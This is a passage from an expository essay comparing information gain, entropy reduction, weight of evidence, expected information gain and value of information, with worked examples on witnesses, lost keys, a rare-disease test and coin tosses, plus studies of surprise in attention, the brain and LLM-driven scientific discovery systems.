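When both witnesses say "red", an agent who hears them one at a time moves from 50% to 80% to 94%, with gains of 0.278 and 0.117 bits, a total of 0.395. An agent who hears both reports at once moves straight from 50% to 94% and gains 0.677 bits. Information gain therefore can't be defended by comparing it to a car's mileage counter, which records both the drive out and the drive home, because a mileage counter would not show a longer trip when the driver skips a stop.

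| Reports | Measure | First | Second | Sum | Both heard at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Information gain | 0.278 | 0.322 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Disagree | Entropy reduction | 0.278 | −0.278 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagree | Weight of evidence | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | Information gain | 0.278 | 0.117 | 0.395 | 0.677 |
| Agree | Entropy reduction | 0.278 | 0.399 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Agree | Weight of evidence | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

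Entropy reductions from successive reports always add up, because the entropy after the first report cancels out of the total. Information gains add up only in some cases, such as when each step rules possibilities out for good. If the owner of the keys finds the pocket empty and then learns that they are in one of two coats, the gains are 3.32 and 2.32 bits. Learning both facts together would give the sum, 5.64 bits.

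*Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* offers a repair. Relative entropy is an average weighted by the new probabilities. Once more evidence arrives, those weights are out of date, so the paper recalculates the earlier gain using the latest ones:

Σ latest(x) × log(after(x)/before(x))

When the witnesses disagree, the first report counted as 0.28 bits at the time. Judged from the agent's final 50%, it counts as −0.32 bits, which exactly cancels the second. When they agree, it counts as 0.56 bits, and the total is 0.677, as it should be. The price is that nobody can state once and for all how much a report taught them, because the figure may change with the next piece of evidence. (*Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain* (2025) uses the same kind of average, weighted by a speaker's beliefs, to measure how far a listener has moved towards them.)

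### Weight of evidence

I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, did most to promote weight of evidence. It gives Bayes' rule a very simple form when there are two hypotheses:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence

For the rare disease, the prior odds are 1 to 999, or −9.96 bits. A positive result is 20 times as probable in a patient who is ill as in one who is not, so its weight is 4.32 bits. That brings the total to −5.64 bits, or a 2% probability of illness. A second positive result brings it to −1.32 bits, or 29%.

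If the disease affected 1 person in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the weight of evidence would still be 4.32 bits, but the information gain about the disease would rise from 0.06 bits to 1.44. Weight of evidence is the closest of the three measures to force in physics because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

But a large weight doesn't always mean a large change of belief. The test never misses a case, so a negative result has infinite weight against the disease. Its information gain is only 0.0014 bits, because the doctor was already 99.9% sure that the patient was well. Each weight also compares only two hypotheses, so no single weight covers all eleven places. Finding the pocket empty has infinite weight in favour of the coat over the pocket, but zero weight in favour of the coat over the desk.

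The idea that relative entropy is an amount of information also comes partly from weight of evidence. *Reference posterior distributions*, a textbook section, starts from the weight an observation provides for distinguishing two hypotheses. In 1951 Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler averaged this weight over the data to define a mean amount of information. For a witness who is right 80% of the time, the average is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, or 1.2 bits in favour of the truth. This average is a relative entropy that compares the probabilities of the data under two hypotheses, whereas information gain compares an agent's beliefs before and after seeing the data. Caticha thinks that interpreting relative entropy as an amount of information raises the same conceptual difficulties as Shannon's entropy.

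### Fifty heads in a hundred tosses

An agent knows nothing about a coin's bias, its long-run frequency of heads, and so spreads probability evenly over every value from 0 to 1. The agent then sees 100 tosses, 50 of them heads. The probability that the next toss will be heads is 1/2 both before and after seeing them, so the information gain about the next toss is zero. But the agent has learned about the bias, which now has about a 95% chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.6. The information gain about the bias is 2.3 bits.

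The gain is different for other questions. It is zero for whether the bias is above 1/2, because the answer is as uncertain as it was before the tosses. It is about 2 bits for whether the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent therefore gained 2.3 bits, about 2 bits or nothing from the same 100 tosses, depending on the question, so the amount learned is undefined until the question is specified.

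*On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) distinguishes the information a sample provides about an unknown parameter from the information it provides for prediction. Before the tosses, the agent should expect to gain 2.74 bits about the bias but only 0.27 bits about the next toss. Past tosses provide information about the next one only through what they reveal about the bias, so the expected gain about the next toss cannot exceed the expected gain about the bias.

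Another problem with entropy reduction is that, for a continuous quantity such as the bias, it depends on the scale. The 100 tosses reduce the entropy by 2.3 bits if the agent describes the coin by its frequency of heads, but by 3.2 bits if the agent uses the logarithm of its odds of heads. The information gain is 2.3 bits either way. This is because, as Caticha points out, the continuous version of Shannon's formula changes when somebody relabels the quantity, and relative entropy doesn't.

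John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that relevant new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but always adds to the "weight" of the argument because the conclusion then rests on more evidence. In this sense, 50 heads in 100 tosses have a lot of weight. Keynes's weight differs from Good's weight of evidence, which can be positive or negative and so can cancel out. When the two witnesses disagree, their weights in Good's sense sum to zero, but each witness's testimony adds to the weight in Keynes's sense.

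The information gain about the bias can fall as evidence accumulates, so it does not measure Keynes's weight. After ten heads in ten tosses, an agent's beliefs are 2.15 bits from the uniform prior. If ten tails follow, the agent has twice as much evidence, but its beliefs are only 1.22 bits from that prior.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a measure called resilience, which captures part of what Keynes had in mind. A probability is resilient if further evidence would not change it much, and one can measure its resilience as 1 minus the largest change that any of a specified set of facts could produce. Before the 100 tosses, a run of ten heads would raise the probability of another head from 50% to 92%, so its resilience against ten more tosses is 0.58. After the 100 tosses, the same run would raise it only to 54%, so its resilience is 0.96. Like information gain, resilience depends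 on a choice, in this case which further facts to consider.

### What an experiment can be expected to teach

Entropy reduction and information gain disagree about individual results, but for someone who hasn't yet seen the result they agree on average. The result goes back to Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. The statistician Dennis Lindley wanted to compare experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His starting point, as *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) describes it, was to treat entropy with its sign reversed as a quantity of information, so that an observation provides as much information as it removes entropy. Averaged over the possible results x, this equals the average information gain:

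Σ P(x) D(posterior given x ‖ prior) = H(prior) − Σ P(x) H(posterior given x)

The owner of the keys, about to check the pocket, has a 90% chance of finding them there, which would give a gain of 0.15 bits and reduce entropy by 0.80 bits. If the pocket is empty, which has a 10% chance, the gain is 3.32 bits and entropy increases by 2.52 bits. Weighted by these probabilities, the gain and the entropy reduction both average 0.47 bits.

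To see why, write out the difference between the two measures for a single result:

information gain − entropy reduction = Σ (posterior(x) − prior(x)) × log(1/prior(x))

where x now ranges over the places where the keys might be. This difference depends on how much each probability went up or down. If the agent's possible posteriors average out to the prior, the ups and downs cancel and so does the difference.

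The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that the posteriors average to the prior. They will if the agent updates by conditioning and uses its own probabilities for the possible results. The assumption fails if the owner is more forgetful than they realise and the pocket is empty half the time. Over many searches, the gain then averages 1.74 bits, while the entropy reduction averages −0.86 bits. The assumption can also fail for constraints that aren't observations, as in Friedman and Shimony's case of the agent who might learn any of several expected values for a die.

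Lindley's average is now a standard criterion for choosing experiments. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) calls it the expected information gain and notes that it is zero only when the data are independent of what the experimenter wants to know. The survey adds that observations reduce entropy on average, but not in every case. *A decade of airborne electromagnetic surveying Lake Menindee (Australia)* (2026) applies the same formula in geophysics.

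When the measurement noise is the same wherever one looks, the expected gain is greatest where the data are hardest to predict. As Caticha puts it, "we expect to learn the most by collecting data where we know the least." For the keys, checking the pocket has an expected gain of 0.47 bits and checking any other single place has 0.08. The pocket is the most likely place, but the owner is less sure that the keys are there than that they are not in the desk drawer, so the result of checking the pocket is harder to predict.

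Caticha calls this use of mutual information (another name for Lindley's average) "very useful and elegant", but also writes in the same book that there is no need to talk about amounts of information. These remarks are compatible because an agent that already has the information doesn't need to know how much of it there is. An agent choosing what to find out does have to compare experiments before seeing any results, which requires a number or at least a ranking.

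### Theorems that pick out a measure

Several theorems show that only one formula satisfies certain conditions. The physicist Arthur Hobson proved one of the first for relative entropy in *A New Theorem of Information Theory* (1969). He required the amount of information to vary continuously with the probabilities, to ignore how people label the outcomes, and to be zero when the posterior equals the prior. When an agent narrows down a set of equally probable outcomes to a smaller set, the amount should be greater the larger the first set and the smaller the second. The last condition, now usually called the chain rule, concerns outcomes that fall into groups:

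total gain = gain about which group + Σ new probability of group × gain within group

Only relative entropy, multiplied by some constant, satisfies all of these.

The chain rule largely determines which measure results. It multiplies the gain within each group by the group's new probability. Using the old probabilities would lead to inverse relative entropy instead. The choice of new probabilities also leads to the ME method's odd answer about Judy Benjamin, the lost soldier. Caticha's doubt about whether Shannon's grouping condition is necessary applies to the chain rule too.

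Baez and Fritz (2014), in *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy*, reach the same formula from a different direction. They consider a system, an apparatus that measures it, and a hypothesis about the system's state given each reading. For example, the system might be a roll of a die, the apparatus might report only "odd" or "even", and the hypothesis might be that the three odd faces are equally probable given "odd", and likewise for the even ones. Combining the hypothesis with the true probabilities of the readings gives a prior over the six faces. Baez and Fritz show that relative entropy, up to a constant factor, is the only measure of how far the truth is from this prior that meets four conditions:

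- If a second apparatus measures the first, the amounts for the two stages add up.
- If somebody tosses a coin to decide which of two measurements to make, the amount is the average of the two, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- The amount is zero if the hypothesis gives the true probabilities.
- As the probabilities vary continuously, the amount may suddenly jump down but not up.

The additivity in the first condition doesn't conflict with the example of the two witnesses, because it applies to stages of measurement, each coarser than the last, with weights taken from one true distribution throughout. In the example, the agent changes its distribution between reports, so the weights change too. Together, the first two conditions serve the same purpose as Hobson's chain rule.

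The proof was inspired by earlier work by Dénes Petz, which contained a flaw that Baez and Fritz repaired. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives a version that doesn't use category theory and assumes only the chain rule, a value of zero when the distributions are equal, a value that doesn't depend on how outcomes are labelled, and a mild technical condition.

In *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, Deweese and Meister (1999) asked how much a single response of a neuron reveals about what an animal is seeing. They objected to the usual measure, relative entropy, because it doesn't add up over successive observations, and proved that entropy reduction is the only measure that does. According to *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), they also proved that relative entropy is the only measure that is never negative.

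Both results assume that the amounts for individual responses average to mutual information. Without that assumption, weight of evidence would be another additive measure, and the squared difference between posterior and prior would be another measure that is never negative.

Given the assumption, information gain is the only non-negative measure, at least among those that depend only on the prior and the posterior. Any rival must differ from it by a term that averages to zero whatever the experiment, so that term must be proportional to the changes in the probabilities, like the difference in Lindley's theorem. For small changes, information gain is proportional to the square of the change, and a small number is much larger than its square. The extra term would therefore outweigh the gain, and for changes in one direction it would make the rival measure negative.

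A neuroscientist who wants a measure whose average is mutual information must therefore choose between amounts that always add up and amounts that are never negative. *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models* (2025) points out that infinitely many measures have the right average, and proposes further axioms for choosing among them to measure how well neurons encode a particular stimulus.

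The choice of measure sometimes makes no difference. *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly* uses entropy reduction to measure the information gained from one response of retinal cells. All directions of motion were equally probable in that study, and with a uniform prior the two measures agree on the first response. They can differ from the second onwards.

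### Information for somebody with a decision to make

Doctors usually order tests to decide on a treatment. The value of information is how much free access to a result would improve the expected outcome of a decision. Suppose that treating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm, and that failing to treat an ill one does 10. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/11, or about 9%. With the rare disease, a positive result raises the probability only to 2%, so the doctor won't treat the patient whatever the result, and the test has zero value even though its expected information gain is positive.

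Values also aren't additive. If the doctor can run the test twice, two positive results would raise the probability to 29% and justify treatment. The pair is worth 0.0075 units, although either test alone is worth nothing.

This sensitive test detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. A more specific test might never flag a healthy person but miss 5% of cases. If 1 person in 1,000 is ill, the expected information gain is 0.0043 bits from the sensitive test and 0.0106 bits from the specific one. How useful each test is depends on how bad it is to miss a case.

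| Harm from a missed case | Value of the sensitive test | Value of the specific test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 100,000 | 0.949 | 0 |

In the last row, the harm is so great that without a test the doctor would treat everybody. A negative result from the sensitive test rules the disease out, and so spares most patients the treatment. The specific test has the greater expected information gain, but it is worthless to this doctor. A negative result from it leaves a risk of about 1 in 20,000, which is still too high, so the doctor would go on treating everybody.

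In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare some experiments without specifying the decision they would inform. One experiment is at least as informative as another if somebody could add random noise to its results to imitate the other's, without knowing the truth. For example, a laboratory report is at least as informative as a careless clerk's copy of it. Blackwell showed that if one experiment is at least as informative as another in this sense, it is at least as useful for every decision. But many pairs can't be ranked this way, including the two tests, because neither test's results can be used to imitate the other's.

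In *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, Ginebra (2007) requires any measure of the information in an experiment to agree with Blackwell's ranking. Many measures do, including Lindley's. Ginebra argues that no single number can capture every aspect of the information about an unknown quantity, so people should choose a measure for the aspect they care about most.

Morris DeGroot had already generalised Lindley's approach in 1962. For any decision problem, one can define uncertainty as the loss an agent expects from its best available choice, and the information in an experiment as the expected fall in that uncertainty. Ginebra shows that some valid measures of information can't be interpreted as a fall in uncertainty. In 1979 José Bernardo used DeGroot's idea to explain what is special about Lindley's measure. He treated a scientist's report of a probability distribution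 as a decision rewarded by a scoring rule. If the score is the logarithm of the probability the scientist gave to the truth, the expected improvement in the score from replacing the prior with the posterior equals the information gain.

Other scoring rules lead to other measures. Under a squared-error score, the improvement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, which can rank two pieces of evidence in the opposite order from information gain. The positive test for the rare disease moves a probability from 0.1% to 2%, while another piece of evidence might move one from 50% to 60%. The first change is larger when measured by information gain (0.058 bits against 0.029), but the second is larger when measured by squared error (0.02 against 0.0007).

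The usual argument for the logarithmic score is that, when there are more than two possibilities, it is the only smooth scoring rule that both rewards honest reports and depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. That is attractive if the scientist simply wants to know the truth, but less so if some errors are worse than others. A navigator would rather be wrong about a ship's position by one mile than by a hundred, and the logarithmic score does not reflect this difference.

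Caticha's view therefore holds for updating, where the prior and the constraint determine the posterior before anyone chooses a measure. For other purposes, the right measure depends on what someone wants to know.

| Measure | Can it be negative? | Does it add up over successive evidence? | Does it depend on the prior? | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | No | Only in special cases | Yes | How far beliefs about a given question moved |
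| Entropy reduction | Yes | Yes | Yes | How much more certain the agent became |
| Weight of evidence | Yes | Yes | No, for two fully specified hypotheses | How strongly data favour one hypothesis over another |
| Expected information gain | No | Yes, if one calculates each step given the earlier ones | Yes | Choosing an experiment in order to learn |
| Value of information | No, if the evidence is free and the agent conditions on it | No | Yes | Deciding whether a result is worth its cost |
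| Resilience | No | No | Yes | How firmly a probability would stand up to further evidence |

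## Choosing between Shannon's quantities and change of belief

Shannon introduced his entropy to solve a problem about telegraphs and telephones, though doctors and gamblers can also use it to measure how uncertain they are. In Shannon's model, a source produces a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, a channel such as a wire carries the signal, and a receiver turns it back into a message for its destination. Noise may corrupt the signal on the way. The engineer wants to know how fast messages can get through and how to keep errors rare. In 2007 Caticha found it ironic that a theory with "information" in its name leaves out how a message affects the beliefs of a rational agent.

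### The length of a good code

Shannon gives the example of a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D, chosen independently with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A simple code would use two binary digits for every letter, but Shannon's code gives shorter strings to the more common letters.

| Letter | Probability | Surprisal | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 bits | 10 |
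| C | 1/8 | 3 bits | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 bits | 111 |

No string in the code is the beginning of another, so the receiver can read 010110 as A, B, C without gaps between the letters. The average length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3, or 1.75 digits per letter. This is also the entropy of the source, because each string's length equals its letter's surprisal.

The match is exact only because all these probabilities are powers of 1/2. For other sources, the engineer can get as close as they like by encoding long blocks of letters together. The four-letter source shows why this works. A block of 1,000 letters nearly always has about 500 As, 250 Bs, 125 Cs and 125 Ds. Roughly 2^1750 of the 2^2000 possible blocks are like this, so an engineer who numbers them needs about 1,750 digits for each. The other blocks can have longer codes because they hardly ever occur.

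By the coding theorem, if a channel carries C bits per second and a source has an entropy of H bits per letter, some code will send letters at any average rate below C/H, and no code will send them faster than C/H. A wire that carries seven binary digits a second can carry up to four letters a second from this source. With the simple code it would carry three and a half. The figure of 1.75 bits is the smallest average number of binary digits per letter that lets the receiver recover the message.

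Noise reduces the rate at which a channel delivers information. Suppose that a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second, that 0 and 1 are equally probable, and that noise changes 1 digit in 100. To find the rate, we subtract the receiver's remaining uncertainty about each digit. This is the entropy of a 99% to 1% split, or 0.081 bits, which leaves 919 bits a second. Subtracting only the wrong digits would give 990, but the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon points out that the same method would give a rate of 500 bits a second even if the channel's output had nothing to do with its input, since half the digits would be right by chance.

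The capacity of a noisy channel is the highest rate of this kind that any source can achieve. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the engineer likes, and that above capacity no code can. Making errors rarer therefore doesn't require more and more repetition, which would reduce the rate almost to zero.

This part of the theory does involve a change of belief. The receiver initially gives each digit a probability of 50%, and after seeing the output is 99% sure which one the sender chose. The information gain is 0.919 bits, the same figure that Shannon's subtraction gives. But this gain is only about the sender's choice. If the digit reports a test result, the theory doesn't cover what the doctor should conclude about the patient.

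### Shannon's axioms and Caticha's objections

Shannon also derived the entropy formula from three conditions on a measure of uncertainty. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. When all outcomes are equally probable, it should increase with the number of outcomes. If someone splits a choice into two steps, the total uncertainty should equal the uncertainty of the first step plus the average uncertainty of the second.

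The four-letter source illustrates the last condition, called grouping. One could first ask whether the letter is A, and the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Half the time the letter isn't A, and the choice among B, C and D then has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The total is 1 + 1/2 × 1.5, or 1.75 bits, the same as before. Apart from the choice of unit, entropy is the only formula that meets all three conditions.

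Caticha doubts that grouping is compulsory, and some other measures don't satisfy it. One of Alfréd Rényi's entropies is the logarithm of 1/Σp², where Σp² is the probability that two independent letters from the source are the same. For the four-letter source it equals 1.54 bits, but calculating it in two steps gives 1.71. It still meets the other two conditions, and it is sensible to ask how often letters coincide, so grouping isn't part of the idea of uncertainty itself. But an engineer designing a code can't drop grouping in this way, because no code for this source can average 1.54 digits per letter.

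Shannon more or less held this position himself, writing that the axioms are "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that the real justification for the definitions lies in their implications. Caticha replies that the axioms give entropy its meaning, so anyone who sets them aside needs some other account of what it measures. This is a good reply to people who use entropy as an all-purpose measure of information, but a weaker one to communication engineers, who can get that account from the coding theorem.

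There is also a dispute about how much information a single outcome gives. If entropy is an average amount of information, then an outcome with probability p ought to give log(1/p). Caticha considers a variable that is nearly always 1 but has a very small probability p of being 0. When it is 0, log(1/p) is very large, yet the message "0" is only one digit long. Caticha concludes that log(1/p) measures how unexpected the outcome was, not how much information it gave.

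Using one digit per outcome is wasteful in a long series. If p is 1/1,000, the entropy is about 0.011 bits per outcome, and a good code uses, on average, almost no digits for each 1 and about ten for each 0. Shannon describes roughly this kind of code, which sends a special string for every rare symbol and then the number of common symbols that follow it. So surprisal measures an outcome's share of the length of an efficiently coded message, as well as a feeling of surprise. Caticha is still right that this length doesn't show what anyone can learn from the outcome about anything else.

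Engineers have to accept another of Caticha's objections, that the formula's result for a continuous quantity depends on the scale used to measure it. But they can avoid the problem by first deciding how precisely the receiver needs to know the quantity. If a length is equally likely to be anything from zero to half a metre, it has about 500 possible values to the nearest millimetre. Identifying one of them takes about 9 bits, whatever unit the length is expressed in.

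### The most that an outcome can teach

Surprisal and information gain are closely related. Suppose that an agent's prior q covers every possibility x that it can distinguish, and that the agent then learns that an event E has happened. Conditioning removes the possibilities outside E and divides the probability of each remaining one by q(E). The ratio of posterior to prior is therefore 1/q(E) for all the possibilities that remain, and the information gain is

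D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(1/q(E)) = log(1/q(E))

which is the surprisal of E. That is why finding the pocket empty, which had a probability of 0.1, gave the owner of the keys a gain of 3.32 bits.

Usually the agent wants to know about something narrower. The doctor's full set of possibilities covers both the disease and the test result, but the doctor only cares about the disease. By the chain rule, the total gain is the gain about the hypothesis plus the average gain within each hypothesis. For someone who already knew that hypothesis h was true, E would have had a surprisal of log(1/q(E|h)), and that is the gain within h. Subtracting gives

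gain about the hypothesis = log(1/q(E)) − Σ p(h) log(1/q(E|h))

where p(h) is the posterior probability of h. No surprisal is negative, so the amount subtracted can't be either. The gain about the hypothesis can therefore be smaller than the surprisal but never larger. The two are equal only if every hypothesis that is still possible made E certain, and the gain is zero if E was equally probable under all of them.

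A positive test for the rare disease has a surprisal of 4.29 bits. It would have been zero if the doctor had known that the patient was ill, because the test never misses a case, and 4.32 bits if the doctor had known that the patient was well. After the test, the patient is still 98% likely to be well, so the average of these two values, weighted by probability, is 4.24 bits. Subtracting this from the original surprisal leaves a gain of only 0.06 bits about the disease (calculated from unrounded values). Nearly all the surprisal came from uncertainty about whether a healthy patient would be among the 5% who test positive.

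The gap is just as wide on average. The laboratory's report has an entropy of 0.29 bits, but the doctor's expected information gain about the disease is 0.0043 bits, about 1.5% of that. The rest of the entropy comes from the test's own errors.

So an agent can learn at most one bit about anything from an outcome with a probability of 1/2. There is no minimum, and the agent may learn nothing about the question at hand from a one-in-a-million outcome. This relation between surprisal and information gain holds only for conditioning on an event. When a gambler accepts that the expected value of a die is 4.5, the information gain is 0.257 bits, but the message has no surprisal unless the gambler had already assigned a probability to receiving it.

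### Television static

Suppose somebody turns on an old television, thinking there is a 1% chance that the channel is off the air, and sees static. If each frame consists of 10,000 dots, each independently black or white with equal probability, then any particular frame of static has a probability of 2^−10,000, so its surprisal is 10,000 bits.

A programme would practically never produce a frame like this, so the first one makes the viewer certain that the channel is off the air. Its surprisal is 10,000 bits plus log 100, or 6.6 bits, which is the gain about the channel. The next frame has a surprisal of 10,000 bits, but the viewer learns nothing more about the channel from it. After an hour at 25 frames a second, the surprisals add up to 900 million bits, and the viewer's gain about the channel is still 6.6 bits.

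Shannon's measure is correct here. Sending an exact copy of the recording would take 10,000 digits per frame, because no code can shorten it. Most television programmes would need far fewer, because neighbouring dots and successive frames resemble each other. The viewer also gains 10,000 bits from each frame about how its dots are arranged, although few people would want to know this.

In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, the computer scientists Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi use a similar example, a shower of randomly coloured pixels, which keeps exciting every simple detector of visual features but soon stops being surprising. They define "surprise" as the relative entropy of posterior to prior, so their "Bayesian surprise" is information gain, not surprisal. Their proposed unit, the "wow", corresponds to a doubling of a model's probability and so equals one bit. In a later paper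 with the same title, Itti and Baldi (2009) write that data are surprising only if they substantially affect an observer's beliefs, however rare the data may be.

They criticized the common practice of looking for outliers, meaning data that the best current model makes improbable. If an observation is very improbable under that model and equally improbable under its only rival, it is an outlier but gives no reason to prefer either model.

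### Where people look and what their brains do

Itti and Baldi tested whether information gain predicts where people look. Eight people watched clips from a set of 50, which included street scenes, video games and television broadcasts and lasted just over 25 minutes in all. A camera tracked each viewer's right eye and recorded 10,192 saccades, the rapid jumps of the eye from one point to another. The researchers computed six maps of each frame. One showed the information gain at each place for a simple model of small image patches. Others showed measures such as the entropy of a patch, the amount of motion, and how much a place stood out from its surroundings. For every saccade, the researchers compared its landing point with points chosen at random.

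The map of information gain was the best at distinguishing where people looked from random points, scoring nearly 20% better than the next best map and 60% better than the entropy map. About 72% of saccades landed where the gain was above average, rising to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at together.

This comparison doesn't quite test information gain against surprisal, because the entropy map measured how varied the pixels were within a patch of one frame, not how improbable the patch was given what had come before. The beliefs were also those of a computer model with 72 feature detectors, and nobody measured what the viewers believed. The change in the model's beliefs predicts gaze well, but that doesn't establish what viewers' brains calculate.

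In most experiments, surprising events also call for a change of belief, so the two are hard to separate. O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013) separated them in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update*. Seventeen people had to look as quickly as possible at each dot that appeared on a circle. For 10 to 20 trials in a row, most of the dots had the same colour and appeared in roughly the same region, so people could learn where to expect them. Then the colour changed and the dots moved to a new region. A quarter of the dots were grey and could appear anywhere, and the participants knew that grey dots didn't help predict where later dots would appear. A grey dot in an unexpected place was therefore surprising but gave them no reason to change their beliefs, while the first dot of a new colour was surprising and did give them a reason.

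People's eyes took longer than usual to reach the dot in both cases, but people looked at it for longer only after a change of colour. On the trial after a grey dot, their eyes took an average of 408 milliseconds to reach the next target, against 402 on ordinary trials. That is no real difference, so people had apparently managed to ignore the grey dot.

Brain scans showed a similar division. Activity in part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, rose with surprisal, while the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front, was active when people updated their expectations. *Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex* describes a region covering the anterior cingulate and a neighbouring motor area as the only one with a significant effect of updating in this task.

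O'Reilly and colleagues remark that updating can happen without surprise. This only seems to contradict the rule that a gain can't exceed the surprisal, because they calculated surprisal from the dot's position alone. If the first dot of a new colour happens to land near the old ones, its position is unsurprising, but people know to start again from its colour, which is surprising.

On each trial of the task in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*, people see a shape and hear a tone, each of which may be "good" or "bad", and then win or lose a little money. At any time, either the shapes or the tones predict the outcome with 90% accuracy, and people have to work out which. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the shapes matter, and loses.

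| Shape | Tone | Probability of losing | Surprisal | New probability that shapes matter | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 10% | 3.32 bits | 90% | 0 |
| Good | Bad | 18% | 2.47 bits | 50% | 0.74 bits |

The more surprising loss is the one that teaches nothing, because it was equally improbable whether the shapes or the tones mattered.

Researchers agree less about where the brain handles each quantity. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* notes that activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate reflected updating in two experiments but surprise in a third, in which no region showed a pure updating signal. Timing may distinguish the quantities better. In *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning*, where people felt a series of stimuli on the skin, electrical activity matched a quick measure of surprise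 from about 70 milliseconds after the stimulus, and matched information gain between 140 and 180 milliseconds. That order makes sense, since a brain can't measure a change of belief before making it. But *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* found that a single measure of surprise correlated with two brain responses that earlier studies had assigned to different quantities.

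Even if these studies agreed perfectly, they would not establish what anyone ought to believe. O'Reilly and colleagues calculated the surprisal and the gain on each trial from an ideal Bayesian learner, so they had to assume a standard of rational belief before they could measure either quantity. A brain could also register the size of every update accurately and still make the wrong updates.

### A program that looks for surprising results

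An automated scientist that pursued surprisal could spend forever on a table of random numbers. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built one that pursues changes of belief instead. A large language model proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, writes and runs code to test it, and then proposes further hypotheses. The system favours lines of inquiry in which the results have changed the model's beliefs.

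To estimate a belief, the system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results of the test and then with them. It treats the answers like tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. The answers given without the results produce a prior distribution for the bias, and adding those given with the results produces a posterior. The score is the relative entropy of posterior to prior, but the hypothesis counts as surprising only if the average belief reaches or crosses 50%.

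The researchers tried this on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. The system found 5% to 29% more surprising hypotheses than other ways of searching. People with postgraduate training in science or engineering agreed that 67% of its discoveries were surprising. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model labelled surprising, people agreed about only 11%. Comparing the model's answers before and after a test therefore worked much better than using its own labels.

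The score has the form of an information gain, but it isn't clear that a rational agent would reach the same posterior. If the model answers "true" 30 times before the test and "false" 30 times after it, pooling the answers gives an average belief of 50%, even if the results were decisive. In another example, from a revision of February 2026, the model was 96% confident that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 51%, and pooling them with its earlier answers gave 74%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a reason for pooling, because the model had ignored its prior. But if the facts were independent and equally strong, their weights of evidence would cancel, and the probability of the hypothesis should have stayed at 96%.

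The same revision replaces relative entropy with the change in average belief, which the researchers found easier to interpret and good enough for guiding the search. The choice of measure affects which discoveries look important, because relative entropy gives more weight to a shift from near 0% or 100% than to an equal shift from near 50%.

The 2025 system also compared every result with the model's initial belief, even after hundreds of other results, so two findings could both count as surprising even if one implied the other. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, corrected this by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior. On average, surprising results in a run of 200 hypotheses fell from about 85 to about 53, and the researchers describe the difference, 37.5% of the original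 number, as spurious. Human experts judged that earlier findings bore on somewhat fewer of the surprising hypotheses, 30% in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

Rewarding the search for the corrected kind of surprise did not, by itself, change how many such results it found. The researchers then made the system avoid hypotheses on which earlier findings had already shifted the model's belief and prefer those unlike any it had tested, and the total rose by 31% on average. *BayesEvolve* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also gave a language model an explicit record of beliefs to guide its experiments. On a set of optimization problems, it needed fewer trials than systems that only remembered their past results.

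How much these scores mean depends partly on how well the model reasons. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that language models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without working through the problem. Recent models that reason step by step did far better. They calculated exact posteriors in an invented protein-classification task, stayed consistent over more than ten observations, and could approximate posteriors that have no exact formula if allowed to run code. With such a model, a discovery system could come much closer to measuring how far beliefs should move. But Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior in that task, because a rational posterior is defined only relative to one. A discovery system has to use the model's own prior, and a result may look surprising only because that prior was poor.

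### Which quantity a question needs

Weaver's remark that a meaningful message and a nonsensical one can be equal in information suggests a test. If replacing every possible message with a meaningless one of the same probability wouldn't change the answer to a question, one of Shannon's quantities is the right one to use. For example, a laboratory that reports "positive" for 5.1% of patients and "negative" for the rest would need just as many binary digits to report "blue" and "green" instead.

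If the answer does change, the question is about belief, and it isn't well defined until someone specifies a prior and a hypothesis. The next step is to calculate the posterior, which is often all anyone wanted. Information gain is needed only to measure how far the belief moved. The following questions all concern the same test for the same rare disease.

| Question | Quantity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
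| How many binary digits per result does the laboratory need, on average, to send a long series? | Shannon entropy of the results | 0.29 |
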